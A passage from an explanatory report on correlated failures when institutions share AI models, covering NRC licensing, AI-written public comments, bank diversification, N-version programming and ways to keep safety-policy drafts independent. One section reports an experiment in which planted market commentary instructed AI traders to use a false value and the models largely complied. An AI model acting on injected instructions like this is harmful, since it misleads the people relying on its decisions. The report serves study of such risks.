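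The false leak rate supports the institute's concern about accuracy. But newer models did not repeat the error, and a ban would prevent useful checks, such as searching an application for contradictory figures. The concern about responsibility is harder to resolve with a better model. Engineers learn where a design is weak by working out the safety analysis themselves, and may not learn this from editing a finished draft. Rule writers at the Transportation Department had a similar fear that they would become proofreaders.

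### AI at the regulator

NRC staff have had their own chatbot, SimplifAI, since August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). NRC slides describe "companions" for technical reviewers, which are versions of the chatbot with selected documents and ready-made prompts. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* also lists Microsoft Copilot, for routine tasks, and tests of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

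The NRC is expanding its use of AI in reviews. Another set of NRC slides shows that its plans for 2026 included using AI in acceptance reviews (the first check of an application), licensing and inspections. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, says the technology is already shortening reviews, as reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026).

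The drafting and review tools overlap. Idaho's drafting tool and the NRC's chatbot have both used OpenAI models, and Microsoft reports that the reactor operator Southern Nuclear uses Copilot agents in its licensing work. This doesn't show that one model has both drafted and reviewed the same application. The applicant's tool also draws on design files, while the NRC's draws on the agency's own records, so some of their errors should differ. The NRC maintains that AI does not replace professional judgement. Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect, said that experts always check the output, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.

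The ready-made prompts may matter as much as the model. They give an inexperienced reviewer the questions a good one would ask, which is valuable to an agency worried about losing staff. But the NRC reviews every commercial reactor in the country. If the prompts omit a question, reviewers who rely on them won't ask it of any applicant, and the same omission in several applications could pass every review.

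### Whether anything keeps the two sides apart

No published NRC or Department of Energy rule seems to require applicants and reviewers to use different models, suppliers or methods. Independence is the first of the NRC's "Principles of Good Regulation", and the October rule still requires the agency to evaluate safety independently. Neither the principle nor the rule appears to specify what independence means for software. In slides on AI in the nuclear industry, the NRC acknowledges that applicants and evaluators both find it difficult to judge completeness without guidance.

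Some plans would bring the two sides' methods closer together. The Department of Energy's team intends to build a "reviewing agent" that checks AI-generated documents against NRC guidance before submission. It also wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing, and source documents may change to make them easier for AI to read and cite, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The NRC took part in the March demonstration.

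Cooperation helps because a regulator that has watched a tool fail knows where to look for its errors, and an applicant that finds a mistake before submission saves everyone time. But if the applicant's reviewing agent and the NRC's companion apply the same guidance with similar prompts, the second check will mostly repeat the first.

A rule requiring the drafter and reviewer to use different AI suppliers would be easy to write but might achieve little, because Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Using different methods would probably help more. For example, an NRC engineer could list a design's hazards before reading the applicant's analysis.

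### Models that grade their own work

A model used as a reviewer might also favour its own writing. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, gave three models evidence from 110 official reports on care homes, foster care and child protection, and asked them to recommend improvements. The same models then scored how well each recommendation agreed with a human-written one, from 1 (no factual agreement) to 3 (complete agreement).

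Edwards and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ gave higher scores to their own output, and suggested that the two models might be biased. Averaging their published scores over the three sets of reports gives a less clear picture:

| Evaluating model | GPT-4o's text | Command R+'s text | Llama 3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writers saw no example** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 2.35 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
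| Command R+ | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| **Writers saw one example** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 2.14 | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| Command R+ | 2.00 | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

All three evaluators, including GPT-4o, rated GPT-4o's text highest when the writers were given no example and Command R+'s text highest when they were given one. The simplest explanation is that a different model wrote the best recommendations in each condition. The study is therefore weak evidence of self-preference, although its evaluators compared each text with a human original, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging a policy on its merits.

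The models' scores did not follow the experts' closely, which is a more serious problem for AI review. No automatic score correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings when both measured the same quality. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Comments from the public

Some of the public comments on proposed American rules come from people who work with the hazard being regulated or live near it. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments from 2016 to 2026 and linked them to the provisions they addressed. Comments can change rules. Agencies took wording directly from 11 percent of the comments linked to provisions they modified and 26 percent of those linked to provisions they added.

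Spangher and colleagues then asked five models how to change the proposed rules in 558 cases and compared the answers with what people had written. Only 21 to 33 percent of the models' claims made a point that a human commenter had also made, and 18 to 30 percent also took the same side. The models commented on 78 to 99 percent of the provisions in a proposal, compared with 46 percent for all the human commenters together.

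On a favourable reading, the models examined provisions that people neglected. They made about as many claims per proposal as people did but spread them more evenly, so they might catch a dangerous flaw in a clause about inspection intervals that nobody else had read. The low match with human comments isn't necessarily a fault either. The benchmark measures resemblance, not quality, so a valid objection that no person raised counts as a mismatch.

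The less favourable reading is that models missed what affected people know. In the cases tested, about three quarters of labour unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Arguments from experience made up 5.8 percent of people's claims and 0.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Procedure was the subject of 16 percent of people's claims and 60 percent of GPT-5-mini's. People may concentrate on a few provisions because they know which ones will cause trouble. For example, a maintenance worker who has seen a valve stick has information that a model can't get from the text of a proposed rule.

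Telling a model to write as a union or an advocacy group did little to supply this information. These personas raised the share of claims that matched a person's by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered more of the points people had made, but mainly because most models wrote three to six times as many claims. The personas brought GPT-4o-mini's writing style closer to people's, but not that of GPT-5-mini, a stronger model. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules worked better, raising its share of matching claims from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. Spangher and colleagues concluded that the models lacked information more than instructions.

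Both readings support using a model to add to public comments but not to replace them. An agency can get the wide coverage by running a model itself, so hundreds of similar AI-written comments would add little and could make it harder to find the few that contain new information. Something like this has already happened in government purchasing. Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, quotes a Transportation Department adviser who said that requests to industry used to bring in about 10 responses and now bring in 500, because "everybody puts it in a chatbot".

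Agencies may then need AI to read AI-written text. The Defense Department has told bidders that it may use AI to analyse their proposals, though people will make the final decisions. At least seven federal agencies already use AI to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. If a model that summarises comments favours procedural arguments as strongly as the tested models did when writing comments, it could leave out the worker's remark about the valve even if the worker had submitted it.

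## Banks with similar risk models and the cost of failing together

If several institutions share an error that no reviewer catches, they may all fail at once. The damage then depends on whether a joint failure does more harm than the same failures separately. In banking, a choice that makes each bank safer can make the whole system more fragile.

### Two institutions, two approaches

Suppose two institutions can each manage a risk by approach A or approach B. Each approach fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The loss is 1 if one institution fails and J if both fail.

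| | Both use A | One uses A, the other B |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exactly one fails | 0 | 0.18 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss | 0.1·J | 0.18 + 0.01·J |

Using different approaches gives a lower expected loss exactly when J exceeds 2, meaning that a joint failure causes a greater loss than two separate ones. If J is 10, the expected loss is 1.0 with a common approach and 0.28 with different ones. If J is below 2, the common approach has the lower expected loss. Partial correlation, as in the earlier shared-draw formula, shrinks the difference in proportion to r but leaves the threshold at 2.

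As with r, neither institution has a reason of its own to consider J. If A is slightly cheaper, both will choose it, and whoever depends on them will bear the extra loss.

### Safer banks, likelier crises

Real banks have a stronger motive to become alike, because sharing risks makes each bank safer. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that when banks spread their investments, each becomes less likely to fail but a systemic crisis becomes more likely.

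Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, set out his model with two banks that each hold one asset. The two assets are independent, and each is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and s. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d. The banks can then swap a share r of their assets. For equal swaps with r between d/s and one half, their formulas reduce to

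P(a given bank fails) = (d/s)² / (2r(1 − r))

P(both fail) = (d/s)² / (1 − r)

When d is a tenth of s, the results are:

| Share swapped | A given bank fails | Both fail | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| One fifth | 0.031 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| Half | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

After a half-and-half swap, the banks hold the same portfolio and can only fail together. Each bank is one fifth as likely to fail as before, but a joint failure is twice as likely. Without the swap, both banks fail only if both assets fall below d. After the swap, one nearly worthless asset can make both banks fail even if the other is worth almost twice d.

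Swapping removes so many single failures that swapping nothing is better than a full swap only when J exceeds 18. For any J between 5 and 57, swapping a fifth gives a lower expected loss than swapping half or nothing. Wagner likewise concluded that full diversification is undesirable when crises bring extra costs, and that the best degree of diversification can be very low.

Pooling safety policies can work better than pooling assets, because merging independent drafts, as in the earlier ensemble example, makes each institution safer without making it more likely that they all miss the same hazard.

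Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but dispute the lesson that regulators should discourage diversification. They measure each bank's risk by value at risk, roughly the loss it will exceed only with some small probability, such as 1 percent. Most swaps lower each bank's value at risk. To measure the system's risk, they add the two banks' holdings together, and the chance that the total falls below 2d stays at 0.02 after any equal swap. But adding the holdings offsets one bank's shortfall with the other's surplus, as though the surplus could cover it. The total also can't be used to tell whether one bank has failed or both, which is the difference that J measures. The choice of measure matters in practice because Wagner's reasoning supports higher capital requirements for diversified banks, while value at risk supports lower ones.

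Nicholas Beale, David Rand and colleagues called this conflict the regulator's dilemma in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). Each bank wants the mix of assets that is safest for itself, and if the same mix is safest for all of them, every bank will hold it. A regulator who worries most about multiple failures would prefer the banks to diversify in different ways, even if some of them end up with a slightly riskier mix. Beale and colleagues suggest giving banks an incentive to diversify differently from one another.

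### Sameness before the 2008 crisis

In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued that financial firms became alike in the years before the crisis. He gave two causes.

Financial firms grew more alike partly because they chased the same high returns. Savings cooperatives became commercial banks, commercial banks moved into investment banking, and investment banks set up their own hedge funds. From 2004 to 2007, the correlation between the returns of different types of financial firm averaged more than 0.9. The average correlation between hedge fund strategies rose from about zero at the turn of the century to around 0.35 by 2008.

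The other cause was how firms managed risk. Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital, built credit ratings into regulation, and banks adopted value at risk and stress tests. Haldane said these models "looked and acted alike". The common rules encouraged banks to measure risk in the same way, much as every oil company drew the same false confidence from the 20 percent formula.

The banks did fail together, with 23 of the largest European and American banks losing at least 90 percent of their market value between the start of 2007 and Haldane's speech in April 2009. It is harder to show that their similarity was to blame. Returns tend to correlate in a boom because rising markets raise most firms' returns, and Haldane did not compare banks that used standard risk models with banks that used unusual ones. He relied partly on an analogy with fisheries, where as few as 10 percent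 of species had collapsed in species-rich coastal waters, compared with as many as 60 percent in species-poor ones. Haldane and May developed the comparison with ecology in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, where they wrote that the new financial instruments were meant to maximise each institution's returns, with essentially no attention to the stability of the system.

Haldane's account also gives a large role to contagion, in which trouble at one bank spreads to others. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, net payouts on contracts that insured against its default came to only about $5 billion. Yet forecasts of world growth for 2009 later fell by more than 5 percentage points. Banks hoarded cash because they were afraid to lend to one another. Some then had to sell assets, which pushed down prices and caused losses at every other bank that held them.

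A forced sale does the most damage to banks with similar portfolios, so similarity and contagion reinforce each other. *A simulation of the insurance industry* makes the same point about insurers, although it also cites research that found only limited damage from the failure of one large American reinsurer.

### What links the owners of safety policies

Contagion is the main reason to doubt that the argument about banks applies to safety policies. Banks lend to one another, insure one another and own the same assets, so one failure weakens the rest. A fall in the market can also use up several banks' capital on the same day. Two hospitals with identical infection policies have no such ties. An outbreak at one doesn't make the other insolvent, and a hazard missing from both policies does no harm until it turns up at one of the sites.

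Physical links between institutions can also make J large, although the objection is right that a high J from banking can't be applied to policies. Two chemical plants may rely on one specialist fire crew, which can't attend both fires at once. Hospitals in a region take one another's patients in an emergency, but they can't if they all close their wards in the same week. If a city's two water suppliers fail together, people have nothing to drink, which is far worse than each failing while the other still runs. The oil companies' shared stock of spill equipment was also a link of this kind.

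Two unconnected workplaces, such as offices in Leeds and Lisbon, have a J of about 2, because an accident at one doesn't make an accident at the other any worse.

In some cases J is below 2 and a common policy is better. Suppose trains on one line pass through two companies' tunnels, and flooding in either tunnel closes the line. A second flood adds almost nothing to the disruption, so J is close to 1. With the failure rates in the first example, the line closes with probability 0.1 if the companies use the same drainage plan and 0.19 if they use different ones.

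Timing also matters more than it does in banking. Two plants that overlook the same hazard will usually meet it in different years, and the second plant may learn from the first one's accident. The accidents coincide only if the same event triggers both, such as a storm, a heatwave, a cyberattack or an epidemic.

A calculation shows how timing weighs against the benefits of a better drafter. If separate policies each miss a hazard with probability 0.1 and a shared policy misses it with probability q, separate policies are better when

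J > 0.18 / (q − 0.01)

A shared drafter that halves the error rate, so that q = 0.05, raises the threshold for J from 2 to 4.5. If two accidents cost 10 when they coincide and 2 when they don't, the average J reaches 4.5 only if at least 31 percent of shared omissions lead to simultaneous accidents. A share that high seems unlikely for falls and chemical burns but plausible for floods and epidemics. If q is 0.01 or less, the shared policy is at least as good at any J above zero.

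These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have estimated J for a group of institutions with similar safety policies. Still, they suggest that different policies are most worthwhile among institutions that depend on each other in an emergency, and for hazards that could strike them all at once. These institutions could share their policies for other hazards.

### AI traders in a simulated market

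In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could become a new source of joint failure in finance. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model per scenario. Then they removed the part of each model's trading that followed the gap between price and value, and measured how closely the rest matched across models.

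The remaining behaviour was substantially correlated. If N traders have an average correlation of ρ and each has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues estimated the second at 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. Eight independent models would have reduced the total to about 0.003.

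More capable models behaved more alike. A pair's average capability accounted for 48 percent of the variation in correlation when measured by one general benchmark and 58 percent when measured by another. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour. Hossain and colleagues' results for wrong answers are consistent with this conclusion.

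The finding about providers is less secure than the one about capability. The models include two each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, so a set of seven contains only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out an effect. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The correlated behaviour wasn't necessarily wrong, since a trend or an analyst's view can be a good reason to trade. Stronger models may agree more because they interpret such information more consistently.

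In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of a single model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As models replaced the noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely, because the models agreed with one another and were right. When models made up the whole market, the price differed from the true value by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

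In the third experiment, every model also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, every trade moved the price towards the true value. When all eight pieces instead claimed that the signal of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure, the price was further from the true value the more models there were in the market. With only models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, moved the price in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 percent for a Gemini model.

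The models were responding to an instruction as well as a false report, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Ross and colleagues did not test whether a market with several kinds of model would have resisted better. They expect it would not, since all the models would have read the same commentary.

For safety policies, the equivalent of the commentary is the guidance, templates and reference documents that many institutions give their models. A capable model will help every institution apply correct guidance, but it may also spread a false assumption more faithfully than a distracted human drafter would. This is speculation. All of Ross and colleagues' evidence comes from a simplified market with one asset, and they repeatedly call it an open question whether the same thing happens in other fields. They sketch how it might happen in medical billing but don't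 test it. A market also combines everyone's trades into one price, which each trader then reacts to, while nothing combines the safety policies of separate hospitals in this way.

### What supervisors say and measure

Financial supervisors worry about AI that many firms share, but have little data on whether it makes firms behave alike. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The FSB's report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), treats dependence on a few suppliers and correlation between firms as separate dangers. Many authorities asked firms which outside AI products they used, but only a few collected data on correlated behaviour,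 for example by asking firms to rank the risk of herding from common data and models.

The FSB proposed indicators for authorities, including how concentrated suppliers are and how easily a firm could replace a supplier. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the indicators cover six areas, including market correlations. The FSB says authorities still find it hard to match indicators to particular dangers. It also found that financial firms seemed to make little use of generative AI in critical functions at the time, though that may have changed.

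The FSB's more recent statements concentrate on security and suppliers. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* describes a consultation on 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI, the last two of which cover cyber, technology and supplier risks. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. He emphasised cyber risk and asked firms to ensure that their critical suppliers were resilient, according to an FSB press release (2026).

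The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), extends the concern beyond finance. A few models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can cause failures in several sectors at once. Bengio and colleagues add that models from different developers may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. Correcting a fault after release is also difficult because it disrupts everyone who relies on the model. The report makes no policy recommendations.

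Ross and colleagues come closest to proposing a direct measurement. They call for "population-level correlation audits", which would test how similarly a group of models behaves, alongside the usual tests of each model alone. They also suggest that institutions might be required to disclose which models they use. Beale and colleagues' work suggests a similar measurement for banks. In their simulations, the banks' exposure to risk and the diversity of their holdings largely explained the expected cost of multiple failures.

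Counting suppliers is much easier than checking whether policies have the same gaps, but it measures a different danger, the risk of an outage. If one company's service goes down, every hospital that relies on it loses access at once. A second supplier solves that problem even if its model makes the same mistakes, but it helps much less with a hazard that both models overlook. A health regulator could learn a good deal about the risk of an outage by asking every hospital which model drafted its infection policy, though it would have to read the policies to find the omissions they share.

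## Separately written software and ways to keep drafts independent

Ten people writing hospital infection policies separately might all leave out the same hazard, so a regulator who found that omission in ten hospitals' AI-assisted policies might be wrong to blame the AI model they had used. Software engineers have argued about a similar problem since the late 1970s, when computer scientists proposed N-version programming. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and a vote decides which answer to use. By the mid-1980s two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

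The technique is most useful if the versions fail independently. Two programs that each fail in one case in a thousand would then both fail on the same case only once in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and determine whether to launch an interceptor. Students could consult textbooks but not one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs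 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so a common teacher can't explain the joint failures. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

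One of the common faults was in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The program could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

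### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said it had tested casual classroom work, with a small program, too few acceptance tests and no common development standard. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own six-version experiment found 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

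Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their students' programs had failed in only 0.07 percent of cases on average, a lower rate than in any of the critics' experiments that reported one. The critics had also counted identical faults without measuring how often the programs failed together, although different faults can make programs fail in the same case. The critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

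Knight and Leveson were right about independence, but they did not conclude that separate versions were useless. When three of their programs voted, the group failed in about 0.004 percent of cases on average, about one-seventeenth the rate for a single program. Reliability varied a lot, though, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some single programs were more reliable than some groups of three.

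### Why separate authors err together

A year before the experiment appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had given a simple explanation, which applies equally well to policies. Some cases are harder than others. Let d(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen author misses hazard x. Two authors who work separately both miss it with probability d(x)². Averaged over all the hazards, this gives

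P(both miss) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right is what independence would predict. The variance can't be negative, so two authors miss the same hazard at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every hazard is equally hard. This is true even if they never copied each other or shared a teacher, because a hazard that one author has missed is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to have missed it too.

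Suppose each author has a 0.02 probability of missing a given hazard in one half of the set and a 0.18 probability in the other half. The average is 0.1, so if misses were independent, two authors would both miss a hazard with probability 0.01. The true probability is 0.0164, the average of 0.02² and 0.18². The ratio between the true and predicted probabilities grows with the number of authors. Five authors would all miss a hazard more than nine times as often as they would if misses were independent.

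Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to authors who use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. The joint miss for one author using method A and one using method B is then

P(both miss) = mean of d_A × d_B = (mean of d_A) × (mean of d_B) + covariance of d_A and d_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the hazards that are hard to find with method A are easy to find with method B, and vice versa, the two authors both miss a hazard with probability 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.0036. This is lower than the 0.01 expected if their misses were independent, although each author still misses one hazard in ten.

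| Hazards that everyone misses, per million | Two authors | Five authors |
|---|---|---|
| If errors were independent | 10,000 | 10 |
| All use method A | 16,400 | 94 |
| One uses method B, the rest use A | 3,600 | 11 |
| Two use method B, three use A | – | 1.3 |

In this example, one dissenter among five authors removes almost 90 percent of the joint misses. Real methods are unlikely to complement each other so neatly. Littlewood and Miller found a positive relationship when they applied their model to data from the 27 programs, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative one in a real project. However, two equally good methods that tend to fail on different things should do better together than one method used twice.

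The second method has to be reasonably good. If it missed one hazard in five, regardless of type, the pair would miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of hazards, more than two authors who both use method A.

Any estimate of the harm done by AI drafting should therefore use what people actually write as its baseline, and those drafts already vary less than they would if their errors were independent. The model also shows why the number of authors matters less than how they work. Two safety officers who trained on the same course and use the same checklist are close to two users of method A. An officer who starts from accident reports and a maintenance worker who starts from the machinery are more like a user of A and a user of B.

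By this reasoning, an AI model can be a useful second method. If only one of five hospitals drafts with a model, there may be fewer hazards that all five miss. The advantage disappears if all five switch to the model. It is also smaller if models learned their blind spots from people's writing, as the study of forecasting errors suggested.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to AI systems that write software. Each of 23 models from several companies attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million random cases, at least two of these 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

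That ratio is lower than the students', but it makes the AI programs look more independent than they were, because one of them failed 10,469 times and greatly increased the number of joint failures expected by chance. The overlap between failures is better evidence. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65 percent of pairs from the same coding system failed in exactly the same cases, as did 55 percent of pairs from different systems. Most of the failures came from two conditions about whether three points would fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The programs failed together on a hard part of the task, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model.

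Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But the worst program accounted for more than half of all failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting therefore mainly protected against choosing an unusually bad program, which is useful protection for a hospital that can't tell a good draft from a bad one.

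### Listing hazards before opening the model

Recent tests of ways to keep drafts varied have used computer code, text prediction and simplified mathematical models of users. None of those described below used safety policies, so their results apply to policies only by analogy.

The remedy that follows most directly from Littlewood and Miller's model is for staff to list the site's hazards first, then ask an AI for its own list and merge the two. In the earlier example, if each list misses one hazard in ten, the merged list would miss between 0.36 and 1.64 percent, depending on whether people and the AI find the same hazards hard to spot. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of what either list would miss alone.

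The order matters because people who have already read the model's list will probably come up with similar ideas. The experiment on money and happiness weakly supports this, because only participants who relied heavily on the model wrote noticeably different essays.

This remedy takes several hours of specialists' time, which a small clinic may not have. The staff's list will also reflect any blind spots from their training. A model can drop an item when it turns the list into prose, so somebody has to check the final draft against the original list.

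### Having the model ask about the site

A person who asks an AI system for a fire policy rarely describes the whole building, and the system fills the gaps with whatever is typical. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse when a system should ask the user instead of guessing. In their mathematical model, users fall into two broad types, and each user differs from their type in a few unpredictable ways. The system may ask about some of a user's preferences, and then guesses the rest from the type that the answers suggest. Each question burdens the user as much as one wrong guess.

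Under these assumptions, it is sometimes best for a system to ask users nothing. A system designed to reduce inequality between users asks more questions, which also makes its output more varied. Without questions, the output becomes uniform in the features that users leave unstated.

Safety policies justify many more questions than this, because a wrong guess can be far worse than having to answer another question. Suppose one site in ten stores chlorine. A system that defaults to no chlorine will be wrong at 10 percent of sites. If a wrong guess is no worse than having to answer a question, a question about chlorine alone isn't worth asking. If a wrong guess is 100 times as bad, the expected harm from guessing is ten times the burden of asking.

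Questions take the institution little effort, though a drafter who faces 200 of them may start to click through without thinking. A more serious limit is that the AI system can ask only about hazards it has identified. It might ask about chlorine but not about a gate that jams in frost. An open question, such as what has nearly gone wrong at the site in the past year, would give staff a chance to mention the gate.

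### Using several models, or specialised ones

Using a second model is easy, and researchers have tested it more directly than the other remedies. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs' outputs by vote in groups of three or five. They then calculated each group's improvement as a share of the improvement expected if its programs failed independently.

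Groups of three programs written by one model achieved 27 percent of that improvement, and groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent. Going from three programs to five didn't help the mixed groups by this measure. Variety may have helped more here than in the earlier tests of changing provider because this test compared different models with repeated answers from one model.

The best model on its own wrote correct programs for 98 percent of the problems, slightly better than the best combination of models. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, than on ordinary ones. If the same is true of policies, using several models will help least in the unusual conditions where a site is most likely to need its policy.

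Policies might gain more from independent drafts than code does, because hazards from every draft can be merged into one list without a majority vote. Producing the extra drafts takes little work, and most of the effort goes into merging them and discarding false alarms.

Asking one model in several ways is a weaker remedy. Nogueira and colleagues mixed plain requests, requests to reason step by step and requests for an unconventional solution, but this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved only from 41 to 44 percent. Rios-Sialer cites research in which raising a model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, produced more incoherence than novelty.

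Specialised models would be a more ambitious source of variety. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied what happens when models learn from text that other models wrote, as future models may learn from AI-drafted policies. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. They then trained each group on its own pooled output for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted the original text.

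A single model trained on everything did best at first but deteriorated quickly. A group of four did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each copy had little text to learn from, but it improved over time. The advantage of variety grew when the researchers used a larger model and more text, and it remained when they added some original text in every round.

An institution that adopted a specialised model would therefore probably accept worse drafts now for variety that benefits everyone later. Few would do this voluntarily, and they would also have to pay for the training. Hodel and West divided their text at random, whereas a software company would probably build one model for hospitals and another for ports. Hospital policies would then differ more from port policies, but every hospital might still use the same model. For hospital policies to differ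 from one another, each hospital would need a model trained on its own incident reports, and most hospitals have too few.

### Looking for what is missing

An institution can also tell its reviewers to look for missing hazards instead of correcting the draft. Evidence from software suggests that this isn't enough by itself. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They reasoned that people who design tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. Similarly, a reviewer who trained alongside the drafter will probably look for omissions in places the drafter has already considered.

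Giving reviewers different starting points should help more. One reviewer could work from accident reports at other sites, and another could follow the night shift around the building without having read the policy. Littlewood and colleagues also think it reasonable for people with different expertise to review a program's requirements. These approaches take more time than reading a draft. They also produce false alarms, since a reviewer looking for omissions will report trivial ones, and a policy that includes them all may become too long to use.

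Comparing policies across institutions can reveal what one policy lacks if another includes it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed in any one test case, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every recorded failure. Comparing only two would have missed many of the failures that programs shared.

The number of policies compared matters most for the hazards that are hardest to spot. If nine in ten drafters miss a hazard and each works separately, the chance that every policy omits it is 59 percent with five policies (0.9⁵) and 12 percent with 20 (0.9²⁰). Comparing policies can't reveal something they all omit, such as the nine criteria absent from all 12 AI companies' frameworks, so whoever compares them also needs a list of hazards from outside the group.

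A regulator, an insurer or a trade association could compare the policies. Reading them would be slow, although a language model could help extract the hazards from each one. Companies may object to showing rivals how they work, or worry that a known gap will count against them in court. If they all adopt the merged list of hazards, their next policies will be more alike.

Institutions would learn most by drafting separately first and comparing afterwards, but separation also limits useful conversation. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. Safety officers at neighbouring ports similarly warn each other about hazards. They need to work apart only until each has written a first list of hazards.
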